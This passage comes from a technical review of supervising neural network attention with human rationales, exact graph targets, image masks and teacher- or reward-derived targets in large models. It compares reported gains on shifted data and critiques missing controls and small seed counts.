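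The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Each score comes from only three seeds, and DeBERTa's score of 0.37 has a standard deviation of 0.24, which is larger than its advantage over random targets. BERT's reversed scores with human targets all have a published standard deviation of zero, so those runs may not have been independent. DeBERTa's average scores with squared error are identical for human and random targets, which may be another copying error. The experiment needs repeating with more seeds and with a control that treats the planted punctuation like any other token.

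When Herrewijnen and colleagues increased λ with half the reviews altered, the reversed score rose clearly with human targets, which also supports the view that these targets provide guidance. SHAP did not reflect such improvements. For BERT with squared error and 25% altered reviews, the reversed score rose by 20 points while SHAP's agreement with the rationales fell from 0.59 to 0.58.

### When the content matters

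The results on ordinary and altered reviews are consistent if an attention loss has two effects. It makes individual examples harder to memorise, and random targets can do this as well as human ones. It can also move attention towards genuine evidence, but only if the targets identify that evidence.

When a model is trained on a few hundred ordinary reviews, memorisation is a serious problem and many words help predict the label, so the first effect can account for most of the gain. Planted punctuation, however, appears in many reviews and always agrees with the label, so noise does little to stop the model relying on it. Something else in training must then favour "superb" over the punctuation, and a rationale can do that.

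Shrestha and colleagues found that random cues worked as well as human ones on VQA-CPv2, which also has a strong spurious pattern. This only appears to be a counterexample, because the pattern is in the wording of the questions, while the cues concerned regions of the image. The cues didn't indicate that the network should ignore the wording, but any loss that made it less confident in its usual answers could help. In the altered reviews, by contrast, the punctuation and the sentiment words compete for the same attention weights.

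Where the model is told to attend can also matter when no spurious pattern has been planted, as in Guo and colleagues' comparison of LeaF with random masking. *GazeAct* (2026) trained robots to handle objects, with attention targets taken from recordings of where human operators looked while controlling them. Its control used artificial gaze, such as targets in the centre of the image or on visually prominent areas. This is a harder control than random regions, since the centre of the image is often a reasonable place to look. Artificial gaze helped on some tasks, but real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task.

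## Whether supervised attention improves accuracy on shifted data

The measured effect of attention supervision on accuracy under data shift ranges from a small loss to a gain of more than 60 percentage points. The largest gains come from artificial graphs in which the researchers knew exactly which parts mattered. On real text, the gains are smaller and depend heavily on the model. "Generalisation" in this literature can also mean accuracy on new examples from the training source, so a reported gain in generalisation may not be a gain on shifted data.

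### Text from other datasets and topics

Stacey and colleagues reported an early success with models that judge how a second sentence relates to a first. Supervising attention with written explanations improved accuracy on the training source and on other datasets for the same task. The supervised models gave more weight to the first sentence and less to punctuation and common function words. This plausibly explains the gain, because a model that neglects the first sentence can only guess from the wording of the second. But the accuracy on other datasets is stronger evidence that supervision helped than the change in attention is.

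Such tests were uncommon. *ER-Test* (2022) points out that most studies of training with explanations had measured only same-source accuracy, and that the exceptions, including the one by Stacey and colleagues, covered few kinds of shift. It proposes testing on:

- unseen datasets, such as reviews from another website
- contrast sets, in which a small edit changes the correct label, for example by replacing "superb" with "dreadful" and keeping the exclamation mark
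- functional tests, which check one ability at a time, such as understanding negation

A model that relies on exclamation marks could still do well on another website's reviews if people there use the marks in the same way, but its errors on the contrast set would reveal that reliance.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* tested its models only on held-out posts from the training datasets, not on shifted data. Across eleven values of λ, the F1 score varied between 0.669 and 0.694 on English posts and between 0.902 and 0.923 on Portuguese ones, with no clear trend. The standard deviation over five seeds was about 0.01 at the main setting, so much of this variation is probably noise. The English F1 score rose to 0.796 after the researchers removed 335 posts with doubtful labels, but they had looked for such posts only among the model's errors,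 so removing them was bound to raise the score.

Another of its measures is closer to a test of reliance. Like Attanasio and colleagues' bias score, it ranks only posts that mention a social group. On English posts, the measure stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 for every value of λ.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* does include a real shift. The task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage, and the shifted test uses topics absent from training. The researchers supervised last-layer attention in four small language models, with three seeds each. The models include ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read text only from left to right. The table shows F1 scores, and the last column gives the ratio of supervised to unsupervised scores on new topics.

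| Model | Familiar topics, no supervision | New topics, no supervision | New topics, supervised | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.10–1.18 |
| Pythia | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83–1.05 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.93–1.02 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.91–1.01 |

Supervision recovered most of the score BERT lost on new topics, but slightly lowered the other models' scores. Without supervision, BERT's score fell by 0.12 between familiar and new topics, compared with about 0.03 or less for the others. BERT may have relied more on topic-specific vocabulary, a fault that supervision could correct. This is only a guess, since it rests on one such model and three seeds, and intervals based on three runs are probably too narrow.

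The attention targets in this dataset are also unusually informative, because they depend on the label as well as on where the evidence is. Annotators marked the words that make up each argument, so a sentence without an argument has no marked words.

The study's main question was whether a developer can tell in advance which rationales will help. It used a measure called sufficiency, the drop in the probability of the correct label when the model sees only the rationale $r$ instead of the whole text $x$:

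$$\text{suff}(x)=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid r)$$

A value near zero means that the rationale alone is enough for the model to make its prediction. The researchers expected such rationales to be the most useful for training, but found little evidence of this. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and the gain was −0.49 over six tasks, which is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

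They also supervised attention on hate speech, film reviews and several other tasks. Across the 14 versions of the tasks and four models, the average F1 score rose in 27 of 56 cases. ModernBERT had the largest relative gain, from 0.50 to 0.61 on hate speech, but BERT reached 0.66 there without attention supervision.

That gain also shows how noisy three runs can be. The researchers trained the models on two versions of the hate-speech data, a broad one that kept every word any annotator had marked and a narrow one that kept only the words all of them had marked. They concluded that the broad rationales worked better because the relative gains were mostly larger. But ModernBERT's supervised scores were nearly the same, 0.61 with the broad rationales and 0.62 with the narrow ones. Its gain was larger with the broad rationales because the unsupervised score in that set of runs was lower, 0.50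 compared with 0.55. Unsupervised training doesn't use rationales, so that difference is noise, and the larger gain is not evidence that broad rationales work better.

On film reviews, the gains described earlier were small in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, and random targets mostly matched them in Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiment.

### Graphs in which the right nodes are known

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms in a molecule and the bonds between them. A graph neural network updates each node using its neighbours and then combines the nodes into one answer. Attention weights can set how much each node contributes. In *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) built tasks for which they could work out the correct weights.

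In the simplest task, the network counts the green nodes in a random graph, so every green node should get equal attention weight and every other node none. The training graphs have 4 to 25 nodes and the test graphs up to 200. A harder test also gives the non-green nodes colours that never occur in training. The second task is counting triangles, also with larger test graphs. In the third, each node is a patch of a handwritten digit, and the researchers add random noise to the test images.

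The table shows test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over 100 runs for the green-node task and at least ten for the other tasks. GIN is a standard graph network, while ChebyNet and ChebyGIN also use more distant neighbours.

| Shifted test | Network | No attention | Attention, task loss only | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green nodes, larger graphs | GIN | 71 ± 22 | 13 ± 7 | 96 ± 9 |
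| Green nodes, larger graphs | ChebyNet | 93 ± 12 | 16 ± 10 | 94 ± 8 |
| Green nodes, larger graphs and new colours | GIN | 26 ± 11 | 11 ± 6 | 89 ± 18 |
| Green nodes, larger graphs and new colours | ChebyNet | 15 ± 7 | 11 ± 6 | 75 ± 17 |
| Triangles, larger graphs | GIN | 22 ± 1 | 20 ± 2 | 22 ± 1 |
| Triangles, larger graphs | ChebyGIN | 30 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 | 48 ± 1 |
| Digits with noise | GIN | 55 ± 11 | 51 ± 28 | 85 ± 1 |
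| Digits with noise | ChebyNet | 80 ± 12 | 80 ± 23 | 92.3 ± 0.4 |

With ChebyNet on larger graphs in familiar colours, supervised attention beat unsupervised attention by 78 points but beat the model without attention by only one, so supervision mostly reversed a loss in accuracy that unsupervised attention had caused. With new colours, supervised attention beat both alternatives by about 60 points.

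Knyazev and colleagues traced the poor performance of attention trained only by the task loss mainly to its random starting values. In the green-node task, a vector of three numbers determines the attention scores, and it should point towards green. The network learned the task when this vector started close to that direction. Otherwise, it gave high weights to the wrong nodes and never recovered, even with longer training. With supervision, every starting vector they followed led to perfect accuracy, although bad ones took longer.

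The loop between weights and values described earlier explains this. Once the wrong nodes have most of the weight, the rest of the network adapts to them.

These results are the best evidence that supervised attention can improve accuracy on shifted data, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The networks drop every node whose weight is below a threshold. In the green-node task, attention also acts directly on the input, so no earlier layer can copy information from a red node to a green one, whereas a layer of BERT can copy information about an exclamation mark to "superb". The shifts are changes in size, colour and noise, and the tasks have no feature that, like the exclamation mark, predicts the label in training but stops predicting it later.

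Attention also had to rank nearly every green node above every other node before accuracy on the green-node task approached 100%. Even at a ranking score of 99%, accuracy was clearly lower, because one missed node makes the count wrong. Missing a word matters less in a film review, which usually contains several useful ones. But human rationales are far less precise than the attention needed in the green-node task, so gains of this size are unlikely with them.

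Correct attention didn't always lead to high accuracy. One version of the method keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead of using a threshold. With supervision, GIN's ranking score in this version was 99.9%, but its accuracy was only 39% on larger graphs and 28% with new colours. A share that suits small graphs is wrong for many large ones. In the triangle task, by contrast, GIN never learned to produce the right weights, so supervision didn't help.

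Correct weights are rarely available for real graphs, so Knyazev and colleagues also tried computing targets automatically. They trained a network without attention, removed one node at a time, and measured how far the prediction moved:

$$t_i=\frac{|y_i-y|}{\sum_j |y_j-y|}$$

Here $y$ is the prediction for the whole graph and $y_i$ is the prediction without node $i$. ChebyNet reached 73% accuracy with these targets in the green-node task with new colours, almost as high as with the correct targets. In the triangle task, ChebyGIN reached 30% with these targets, no better than without attention.

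On real data, the researchers trained on small graphs of proteins or scientific collaborations and tested on sets that included much larger ones. Over ten runs, supervising attention with the automatic targets gave accuracy 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than training it only by the task loss. Each gain was smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy with task-loss training. On one protein dataset, attention trained only by the task loss had already raised accuracy from 30% to 52%, so it doesn't always do harm. The automatic targets can also pass on a spurious pattern, as a teacher model's attention can.

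### Birds on the wrong background

The image studies discussed here mainly supervise heatmaps, not attention weights, so their results may not carry over to attention weights in a Transformer.

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, applied Grad-CAM to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find the part of each training image that matched prompts such as "a photo of a bird". They then trained a separate classifier, a ResNet-50 convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with an input-gradient penalty adapted from Ross and colleagues. The penalty for each image is $\lambda\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}(1-A)\right|$, where $A$ is the Grad-CAM map from CLIP, scaled from 0 to 1.

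The experiments used two versions of Waterbirds, one with 95% of the training birds on a matching background and the other with 100%. The test photos in both versions differ in distribution from the training photos because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

Averaged over ten runs with 95% matching, the method's worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of the best alternative, class weighting, which gives more weight to the rarer class. With 100% matching, it was 15.2 points higher than that of the best alternative and about 22 points higher than that of class weighting. The larger gain makes sense, since a model trained only on the task loss can learn from the exceptions in the 95% version but has none to learn from in the 100% version.

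Petryk and colleagues also reversed the task, testing whether the classifier recognised the background. They used the same fully matched training images but replaced the prompts with ones about landscapes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. Because the training labels were the same for both tasks, the information about what to classify came from the attention target.

A less artificial test used five kinds of red meat from a collection of food photos. The training photos contain wrong labels and other noise, while the test photos were cleaned more thoroughly. Supervising attention raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%, with standard deviations below one point. However, a network with an extra attention branch, trained only by the task loss, reached 69.4%.

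This branch produces a map that the network multiplies with its own features, so the map is much closer to attention weights than a heatmap is. Petryk and colleagues used CLIP maps to supervise it directly on the 95% version of Waterbirds. Validation accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 87.3% when they used the same CLIP maps to supervise input gradients. The comparison doesn't include the unsupervised branch, so it doesn't show whether supervising the map helped.

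Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, replaced CLIP's maps with hand-drawn boxes around the birds, and used boxes for only 1% of the training images. Their main loss decreases as a larger share of the network's positive attributions falls inside the box, but it doesn't constrain which features the network uses there. The network was a B-cos ResNet-50, whose design makes its attributions follow directly from its computation.

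On the fully matched version of Waterbirds, the results over four runs were:

| Accuracy (%) | No guidance | Loss on the share of attributions in the right area | Loss on the absolute difference from the right area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the bird, waterbirds on land | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 51.1 ± 1.9 |
| Classifying the bird, all photos | 68.7 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.1 | 69.5 ± 0.2 |
| Classifying the background, waterbirds on land | 56.6 ± 2.4 | 62.8 ± 2.1 | 58.8 ± 5.0 |
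| Classifying the background, all photos | 80.1 ± 0.2 | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 82.2 ± 0.9 |

For the background task, the right area was everything outside the box. The two unguided figures for waterbirds on land add up to 100% because every such photo that a network classifies as a waterbird counts as an error on the background task.

This makes the table a good substitute for a random-target control. Without guidance, the network classified 43% of the waterbirds on land as waterbirds. Guidance towards the background lowered that to 37%, and guidance towards the bird raised it to 56%, which still left 44% misclassified. Ordinary regularisation can't explain why the same loss moved accuracy in opposite directions, so the content of the target must have mattered.

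Rao and colleagues also had a harder time choosing their settings. Every bird in their validation photos was on its usual background, so they couldn't use these photos to tell which setting would work best after the shift. Petryk and colleagues had validation photos that were balanced like the test photos. This may explain part of their larger gain, although the studies also used different networks and targets.

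Rao and colleagues tested networks on two standard collections of everyday photos, with test images from the same source as the training images. Networks whose attributions fell inside the boxes more often tended to have lower F1 scores, although a few improved by up to 1.4 points. People often appear next to bicycles in both the training and test photos, so a network that ignores the person loses a useful clue. A same-source test can therefore make guidance look worse than it would on shifted data.

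### CAMAL and the quality of heatmaps

*CAMAL* has some of the most detailed recent evidence on heatmap supervision, but it contains no shifted test. For each training image, let $H$ be the Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class and $M$ a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The method computes the average heat inside and outside the mask:

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum H M}{\sum M},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum H(1-M)}{\sum (1-M)}$$

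It then adds $\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$ to the task loss, with λ set to 1, which rewards heat on the whole object and penalises heat elsewhere. Many earlier losses only penalise heat outside the object, so they don't increase when the heatmap shrinks to a small part of it.

Averaging penalizes heat on a small spurious feature only weakly. Suppose the object fills 10% of the image and a watermark outside it fills 1%. Full heat on the object lowers the added loss by 1, but full heat on the watermark raises it by only 0.01. A network could therefore bring this loss close to its minimum and still highlight the watermark.

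Computing each image's heatmap separately is slow because each one needs its own backward pass through the network. *CAMAL* adds up the correct-class scores for the whole batch and computes all the heatmaps in one pass. This gives the same heatmaps as long as the network processes each image independently. Training still took 50% to 73% longer for most of the networks tested.

They tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans and on photos of 37 kinds of pets and 102 kinds of flowers. They split each dataset into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. The overlap score is the area that the highlighted region and the mask share, divided by the total area the two cover.

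| Dataset | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 2–14% | 34–44% |
| Pets | 4–11% | 67–80% |
| Flowers | 2–10% | 70–81% |

A heatmap that highlights only a dog's face gets a low score, because the mask covers the whole dog. The low scores after ordinary training therefore don't show that those networks used the background.

To check whether the highlighted pixels affected the output, the researchers removed the hottest pixels first and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. They also added pixels to a blank image in the same order. The abstract reports an improvement of over 35% in this faithfulness test, but that is relative to networks trained towards CLIP's maps. Relative to ordinary training, the area under the removal curve was 13.6% lower and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher. Supervision may have produced this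 smaller improvement by making the networks rely more on the object, or by making the heatmaps cover more of the object, so that removing the hottest pixels would take more evidence away from any network.

Accuracy also improved in most cases. Each cell shows accuracy in percent after ordinary training and then with CAMAL.

| Network | Breast ultrasound | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.1 → 84.1 | 73.9 → 78.2 | 90.1 → 92.4 |
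| ConvNeXt | 71.9 → 83.8 | 72.8 → 81.5 | 92.6 → 93.5 |
| EfficientNet | 83.3 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 85.6 | 94.9 → 95.6 |
| ViT | 70.3 → 82.3 | 86.6 → 84.0 | 88.6 → 93.8 |
| Swin | 85.3 → 87.8 | 89.4 → 90.8 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| MaxViT | 89.0 → 89.6 | 93.8 → 93.9 | 98.6 → 98.2 |

Some of the largest gains probably came from avoiding bad runs. After ordinary training, ViT, an image Transformer, had a standard deviation across runs of 10.7 points on the ultrasound scans and 9.9 on the flowers. With CAMAL, these fell to 2.8 and 1.0.

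Heatmaps trained towards CLIP's maps overlapped with the true masks by only 2% to 13%, about as little as after ordinary training. Yet CAMAL was more accurate than the networks trained towards CLIP's maps in only half of the 18 comparisons. Those networks also beat the ordinary ones in 13 of 18 cases, although these figures come from separate sets of runs. On same-source images, then, a poor target helped accuracy about as much as a precise one. *CAMAL* similarly concludes that the main benefit of precise masks is better heatmaps, not higher accuracy.

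They also tried the method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. The agents played four scenarios based on the video game Doom, such as shooting monsters or dodging projectiles. There is no correct class here, so the researchers computed the heatmap for the agent's estimate of its future reward. Over five runs per scenario, the heatmaps matched the masks much better with the method. The average reward was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents played the scenarios they had trained on, so this was not a test on shifted data either.

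### What separates the larger gains from the small ones

Supervising attention seems to help most when the training data contain a strong spurious pattern that the attention target clearly excludes. On Waterbirds, guidance helped far more when the background always matched the bird than when 5% of the training photos were exceptions. BERT's gain on new topics fits this too, since changing topics hurt BERT more than the other models. But a large drop in accuracy doesn't always mean supervision will help much. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, accuracy dropped most on Amazon reviews, where supervision added only 0.2 points. Reviews on another site may simply be harder to classify, which attention targets can't fix.

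The bird experiments also had an advantage that developers often lack, because the background was a known problem and occupied a different part of the image from the bird. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that their method only works when the spurious and relevant features are in different places. It couldn't, for example, stop a network from using people's race to estimate their age.

The evidence is mixed on whether attention targets need to be precise. On graphs, exact targets produced the largest gains, and attention had to be almost perfect. In photos, the effect of precision depends on the loss. Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by up to 50% in one of the collections of everyday photos. This barely affected networks trained to increase the share of attributions inside the box, but clearly harmed those trained to match the box. They didn't report this test on Waterbirds, so their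 results don't show how much precision matters after a shift.

Weaker models often gain more. In the CAMAL experiments, the three largest gains were in the three cases where ordinary training gave less than 73% accuracy. On noisy digits, GIN gained 30 points over no attention, while the stronger ChebyNet gained 12. But an unlucky set of baseline runs makes a model look weak and its gain look large, as with ModernBERT on hate speech. A model can also be too weak to learn the target, like GIN in the triangle task. GPT-Neo had the lowest F1 score on new topics and gained nothing.

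The effect of supervised attention is least clear for small training sets. Herrewijnen and colleagues found larger gains with few reviews, but these mostly didn't depend on the attention target. BERT's gain on new topics came with 4,000 training sentences, so a very small dataset isn't necessary for a gain. Comparing these studies can't settle how training set size affects the gain, because they also differ in task, model and target.

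The strongest image results also leave open whether attention weights are a good place to apply the correction. A direct test would train an image Transformer on the fully matched Waterbirds photos with a loss on its attention weights, and compare the results with those from training with a heatmap loss and with random targets. The validation photos would also need matching backgrounds, so that nobody could use shifted data to choose λ.

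## Attention targets from teachers and rewards in large models

A bird classifier gives one answer per photo, so a person can mark where it should attend by drawing one box per photo. A large language model writes its answer token by token, and each new token has its own attention weights over everything before it. For an answer of 8,192 tokens, the length limit in one of the experiments below, a single head computes about 34 million weights. Nobody can mark which of them are right, and many steps of a long solution may not have one right place to attend.

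Researchers have used teacher models or rewards to supply attention targets. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (2026) trains a small model to match a teacher's attention to key words at each step of a solution. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead rewards a model for attending to the parts of an image that aren't white. This reward needs no annotation, but it can also favor attention to irrelevant marks such as watermarks, which usually aren't white.

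### Reinforcing the attention behind a good answer

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, build on the standard method for training models to reason, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each question, here eight, and a program gives each response a reward $r_i$. In these experiments the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the response has the required format. The advantage of a response is how much better it scored than its group:

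$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight responses are right and all eight have the correct format, the right ones each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. GRPO then makes the tokens of the right responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

Reinforced Attention Learning (RAL) keeps this training and adds a term for attention:

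1. For each generated token $t$, take the attention weights in the final layer, average them over all heads, and rescale them so that the weights on earlier positions sum to one. Call the result $p_t$.
2. Compare $p_t$ with $p_t^{\text{old}}$, the attention at the same token when the model wrote the response. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69.
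3. Multiply the divergence by the response's advantage and average over the tokens.

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[A_t\,\text{JSD}\!\left(p_t\,\|\,p_t^{\text{old}}\right)\right]$$

After a good response, the added term keeps attention close to the old pattern, so the target is the model's own earlier attention. After a bad response, it pushes attention away from that pattern. The term has no effect until other updates have moved the weights, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero while the current attention equals the old attention.

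In the three-token example, suppose a model gives a weight of 0.2 to "superb", 0.7 to the exclamation mark and 0.1 to the filler, answers "positive", and receives an advantage of 1. Another update then changes the weights to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The gradient of the divergence is +0.026 for the score of "superb" and −0.026 for the score of the exclamation mark, so gradient descent moves weight from "superb" back to the exclamation mark.

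Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, on questions about images and videos. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large photos) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| MuirBench (several images) | 44.9 | 43.9 | 47.4 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
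| NExT-QA (actions in videos) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| LongVideoBench (long videos) | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| Video-MMMU (expert knowledge in videos) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

RAL beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of the seven video benchmarks. But GRPO made the model worse on six of the image benchmarks, so avoiding that decline accounts for much of RAL's advantage. On V*, for example, RAL scored 4.7 points higher than GRPO but only 2.6 points higher than the model before this training.

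Li and colleagues describe the attention term as a regulariser, so it might help by limiting how far attention drifts, regardless of what the model attends to. Shuffling the advantages among the responses in each group would test this, but they report no such control. The best sign that the term does more than this is that its benefit on V* grew with the detail in the image, from 1.6 points with 512 image tokens to 6.3 with 2,048.

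A version of RAL that answers without writing out its reasoning beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks. But the GRPO model did write out its reasoning, and that difference may explain the gain.

In the distillation variant, the 7-billion-parameter model writes a response and a 32-billion-parameter teacher processes the same text. The added loss is the divergence between their attention at each token, and it has no advantage term. Compared with distillation that matches only the output probabilities, this raised scores on seven of eight image benchmarks, including a 4.2-point gain on V*. It also raised scores on five of seven video benchmarks and tied on the other two video benchmarks. As with any teacher-made target, the student may also copy the teacher's spurious patterns.

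### What a reward for the right answer can teach

RAL's reward contains no information about where the model should look. Suppose the training photos show waterbirds on water, and some of the birds are too small to recognise. Responses that use the water will be right more often, so they will have positive advantages, and RAL will preserve their attention to the water. If all eight responses are right because of the water, every advantage is zero and neither part of the loss corrects the model.

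*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) shows that a reward for correct answers can improve scores on visual benchmarks even when training provides no visual information. It calls these improvements "blind gains". When the training task's answers required the image, however, a model trained without images and then tested with them showed almost none of the usual gain. Long training with real images can also damage the model's ability to locate and read things, while its benchmark gains remain, if the vision encoder (the part that turns an image into tokens) is trainable. RAL kept the encoder fixed, which may have avoided this damage.

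A reward can also come from the attention maps themselves, as *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The method trains a small network to score the attention and internal vectors behind each response, and adds that score to the GRPO advantage. The network learns to rank correct responses above incorrect ones, and real attention maps above scrambled ones. The network relies on the attention maps, since shuffling them lowered its ranking accuracy from 78.6% to 62.5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 85.3% to 75.7% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

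The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, rose from 52.6% to 56.0% with the smaller model and from 61.7% to 65.1% with the larger one. But the scoring network learned to score attention from which final answers were right. If attending to an exclamation mark leads to right answers in training, the network will probably score that attention highly.

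### A teacher that has read the solution

*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) makes the attention target more informative by showing the teacher the solution. The method, On-Policy Attention Self-Distillation (OPASD), uses two copies of one model. The student receives a maths problem and writes an answer. The teacher, a copy frozen before training, receives the problem and a verified solution, then processes the student's answer.

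Ordinary self-distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. OPASD also trains the student's final-layer attention, averaged over heads, to match the teacher's. The difficulty is that the teacher can attend to the solution, which the student can't see. Arib and colleagues remove the weights on those positions and rescale the rest. If $V$ is the set of positions the student can see and $a_i$ is the teacher's weight on position $i$, the target is

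$$t_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_{j\in V}a_j}$$

Suppose the teacher puts 0.6 of its attention on the solution, 0.3 on a condition in the problem and 0.1 on an earlier calculation. The student's targets are then 0.75 for the condition and 0.25 for the calculation. The solution can still influence these targets, because the teacher had read it before dividing its attention between the condition and the calculation. Arib and colleagues prove that this distribution has the smallest divergence from the teacher's full attention of all distributions over the visible positions.

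They trained Qwen3 language models of three sizes and tested them on four sets of competition problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over twelve attempts per problem.

| Model size | Before training | Token loss only | OPASD | Gain over token loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 | 4.98 |
| 4 billion parameters | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 | 8.40 |
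| 8 billion parameters | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 | 5.97 |

More than half of the largest gain, 8.40 points, comes from avoiding a decline, because training on token probabilities alone made the 4-billion-parameter model 4.4 points worse than before. During training, the token-only model's responses also grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens, while the OPASD model's stayed between 1,000 and 1,600. When Arib and colleagues raised the test's length limit from 16,000 to 38,000 tokens, the gain shrank from 8.4 to 5.8 points, so the token-only model had probably reached the shorter limit on some problems.

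They varied the losses on the smallest model:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token loss only | 29.04 |
| Attention loss only | 30.97 |
| Both, λ = 0.25 | 33.75 |
| Both, λ = 0.5 | 34.02 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 32.85 |
| Both, λ = 2 | 31.82 |

The two losses together helped more than either alone. Accuracy fell when the attention loss was weighted above 0.5, although even a weight of 2 gave better results than the token loss alone. OPASD also limited large token losses differently from the original token-only method, but using OPASD's setting in the token-only method raised its score only to 29.09, so the attention loss seems to cause the gain.

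It's less clear that the loss works by guiding attention to the right steps. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the student's attention nearly matched its target, the teacher's attention, from the start. The average divergence over the first 20 training steps was only 0.0055, less than 1% of the maximum. The teacher is also the original model with its parameters frozen, so matching its attention keeps the student close to its starting point. That could prevent the drift towards long, repetitive responses even if the solution added nothing useful to the target. The paper doesn't include a control with the same frozen teacher but no solution, which would separate these explanations.

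Arib and colleagues included a partial random control. They moved the attention on the solution to positions in the shared prompt, distributing it either in proportion to the teacher's attention there or with those proportions shuffled. Average accuracy was 31.39% with the teacher's proportions and 32.15% with the shuffled ones, both below the 34.02% from removing the attention on the solution and rescaling. Following the teacher more closely didn't help in this comparison. But the rest of the target still came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show how well a fully random target would work.

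OPASD did best when it supervised only the final layer. Average accuracy on the smallest model fell to 32.5% when it supervised the last two layers and 31.0% when it supervised the last three. Ferreira and colleagues had found that supervising the final layer left a text classifier's reliance on words mostly unchanged, so the higher accuracy from supervising this layer doesn't show that the model relies on different evidence.

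### Rewarding attention to a marked region

People can still mark an object in an image, even if they can't mark the right attention for every word of the reasoning. Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, use such marks in a model called SAYO. They took about 20,000 questions about photos and charts and found the box around the object each question concerns. For the 30% of generated tokens where the model is least certain what to write next, they compute the ratio $x$ of the average attention on a patch inside the box to the average over the whole image. Leaving out a small constant, the reward is

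$$\tanh(\log x)=\frac{x^2-1}{x^2+1}$$

SAYO gives a patch in the box a reward of 0.6 if it gets twice the average attention and −0.6 if it gets half the average. The main version adds only a reward for the correct format. It doesn't reward correct answers, so a correct guess based on the background gets no extra reward.

GRPO uses this reward to make some responses more likely, without sending a gradient through the attention weights. A model could therefore raise its reward by writing words that tend to occur with attention to the object, such as the object's name.

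Average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Reward, in addition to format | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.64 | 50.49 |
| Correct answers | 60.92 | 53.32 |
| Attention to the box | 63.96 | 53.77 |
| Both | 64.27 | 54.10 |

Rewarding attention raised the Qwen model's score 3 points more than rewarding correct answers did, but the difference for the InternVL model was only 0.45 points. In their main results, Ou and colleagues report a score of 65.70% for the trained Qwen model, which doesn't match any of these runs, so the exact gain is uncertain.

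### Using attention to assign credit

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, although some tokens may depend much more on the image than others. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more credit to the tokens whose attention looks most appropriate. It does this without adding a loss that matches attention to a target.

VAttnPO gives a frozen copy of the model the image, the question and the correct answer, and uses that copy's attention over the image patches as a reference. For each token in a response, it measures how closely the attention matches the reference, subtracts the response's average similarity, and adds the difference to the token's advantage. If the advantage is 1 and three tokens have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their advantages become 1.1, 1 and 0.9. The full method also gives these adjustments more weight towards the end of a response,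 then rebalances them so that the average advantage stays the same. The attention weights change only through ordinary training on the tokens.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, VAttnPO raised the average over six image benchmarks from 70.97 with GRPO to 73.50. The gains on two other models were smaller, at 0.91 and 0.56 points. Zheng and colleagues also ran the most informative controls among these methods:

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average score |
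|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.97 |
| VAttnPO | 73.50 |
| Reference from a wrong answer | 68.92 |
| Reference with its patches shuffled | 70.46 |
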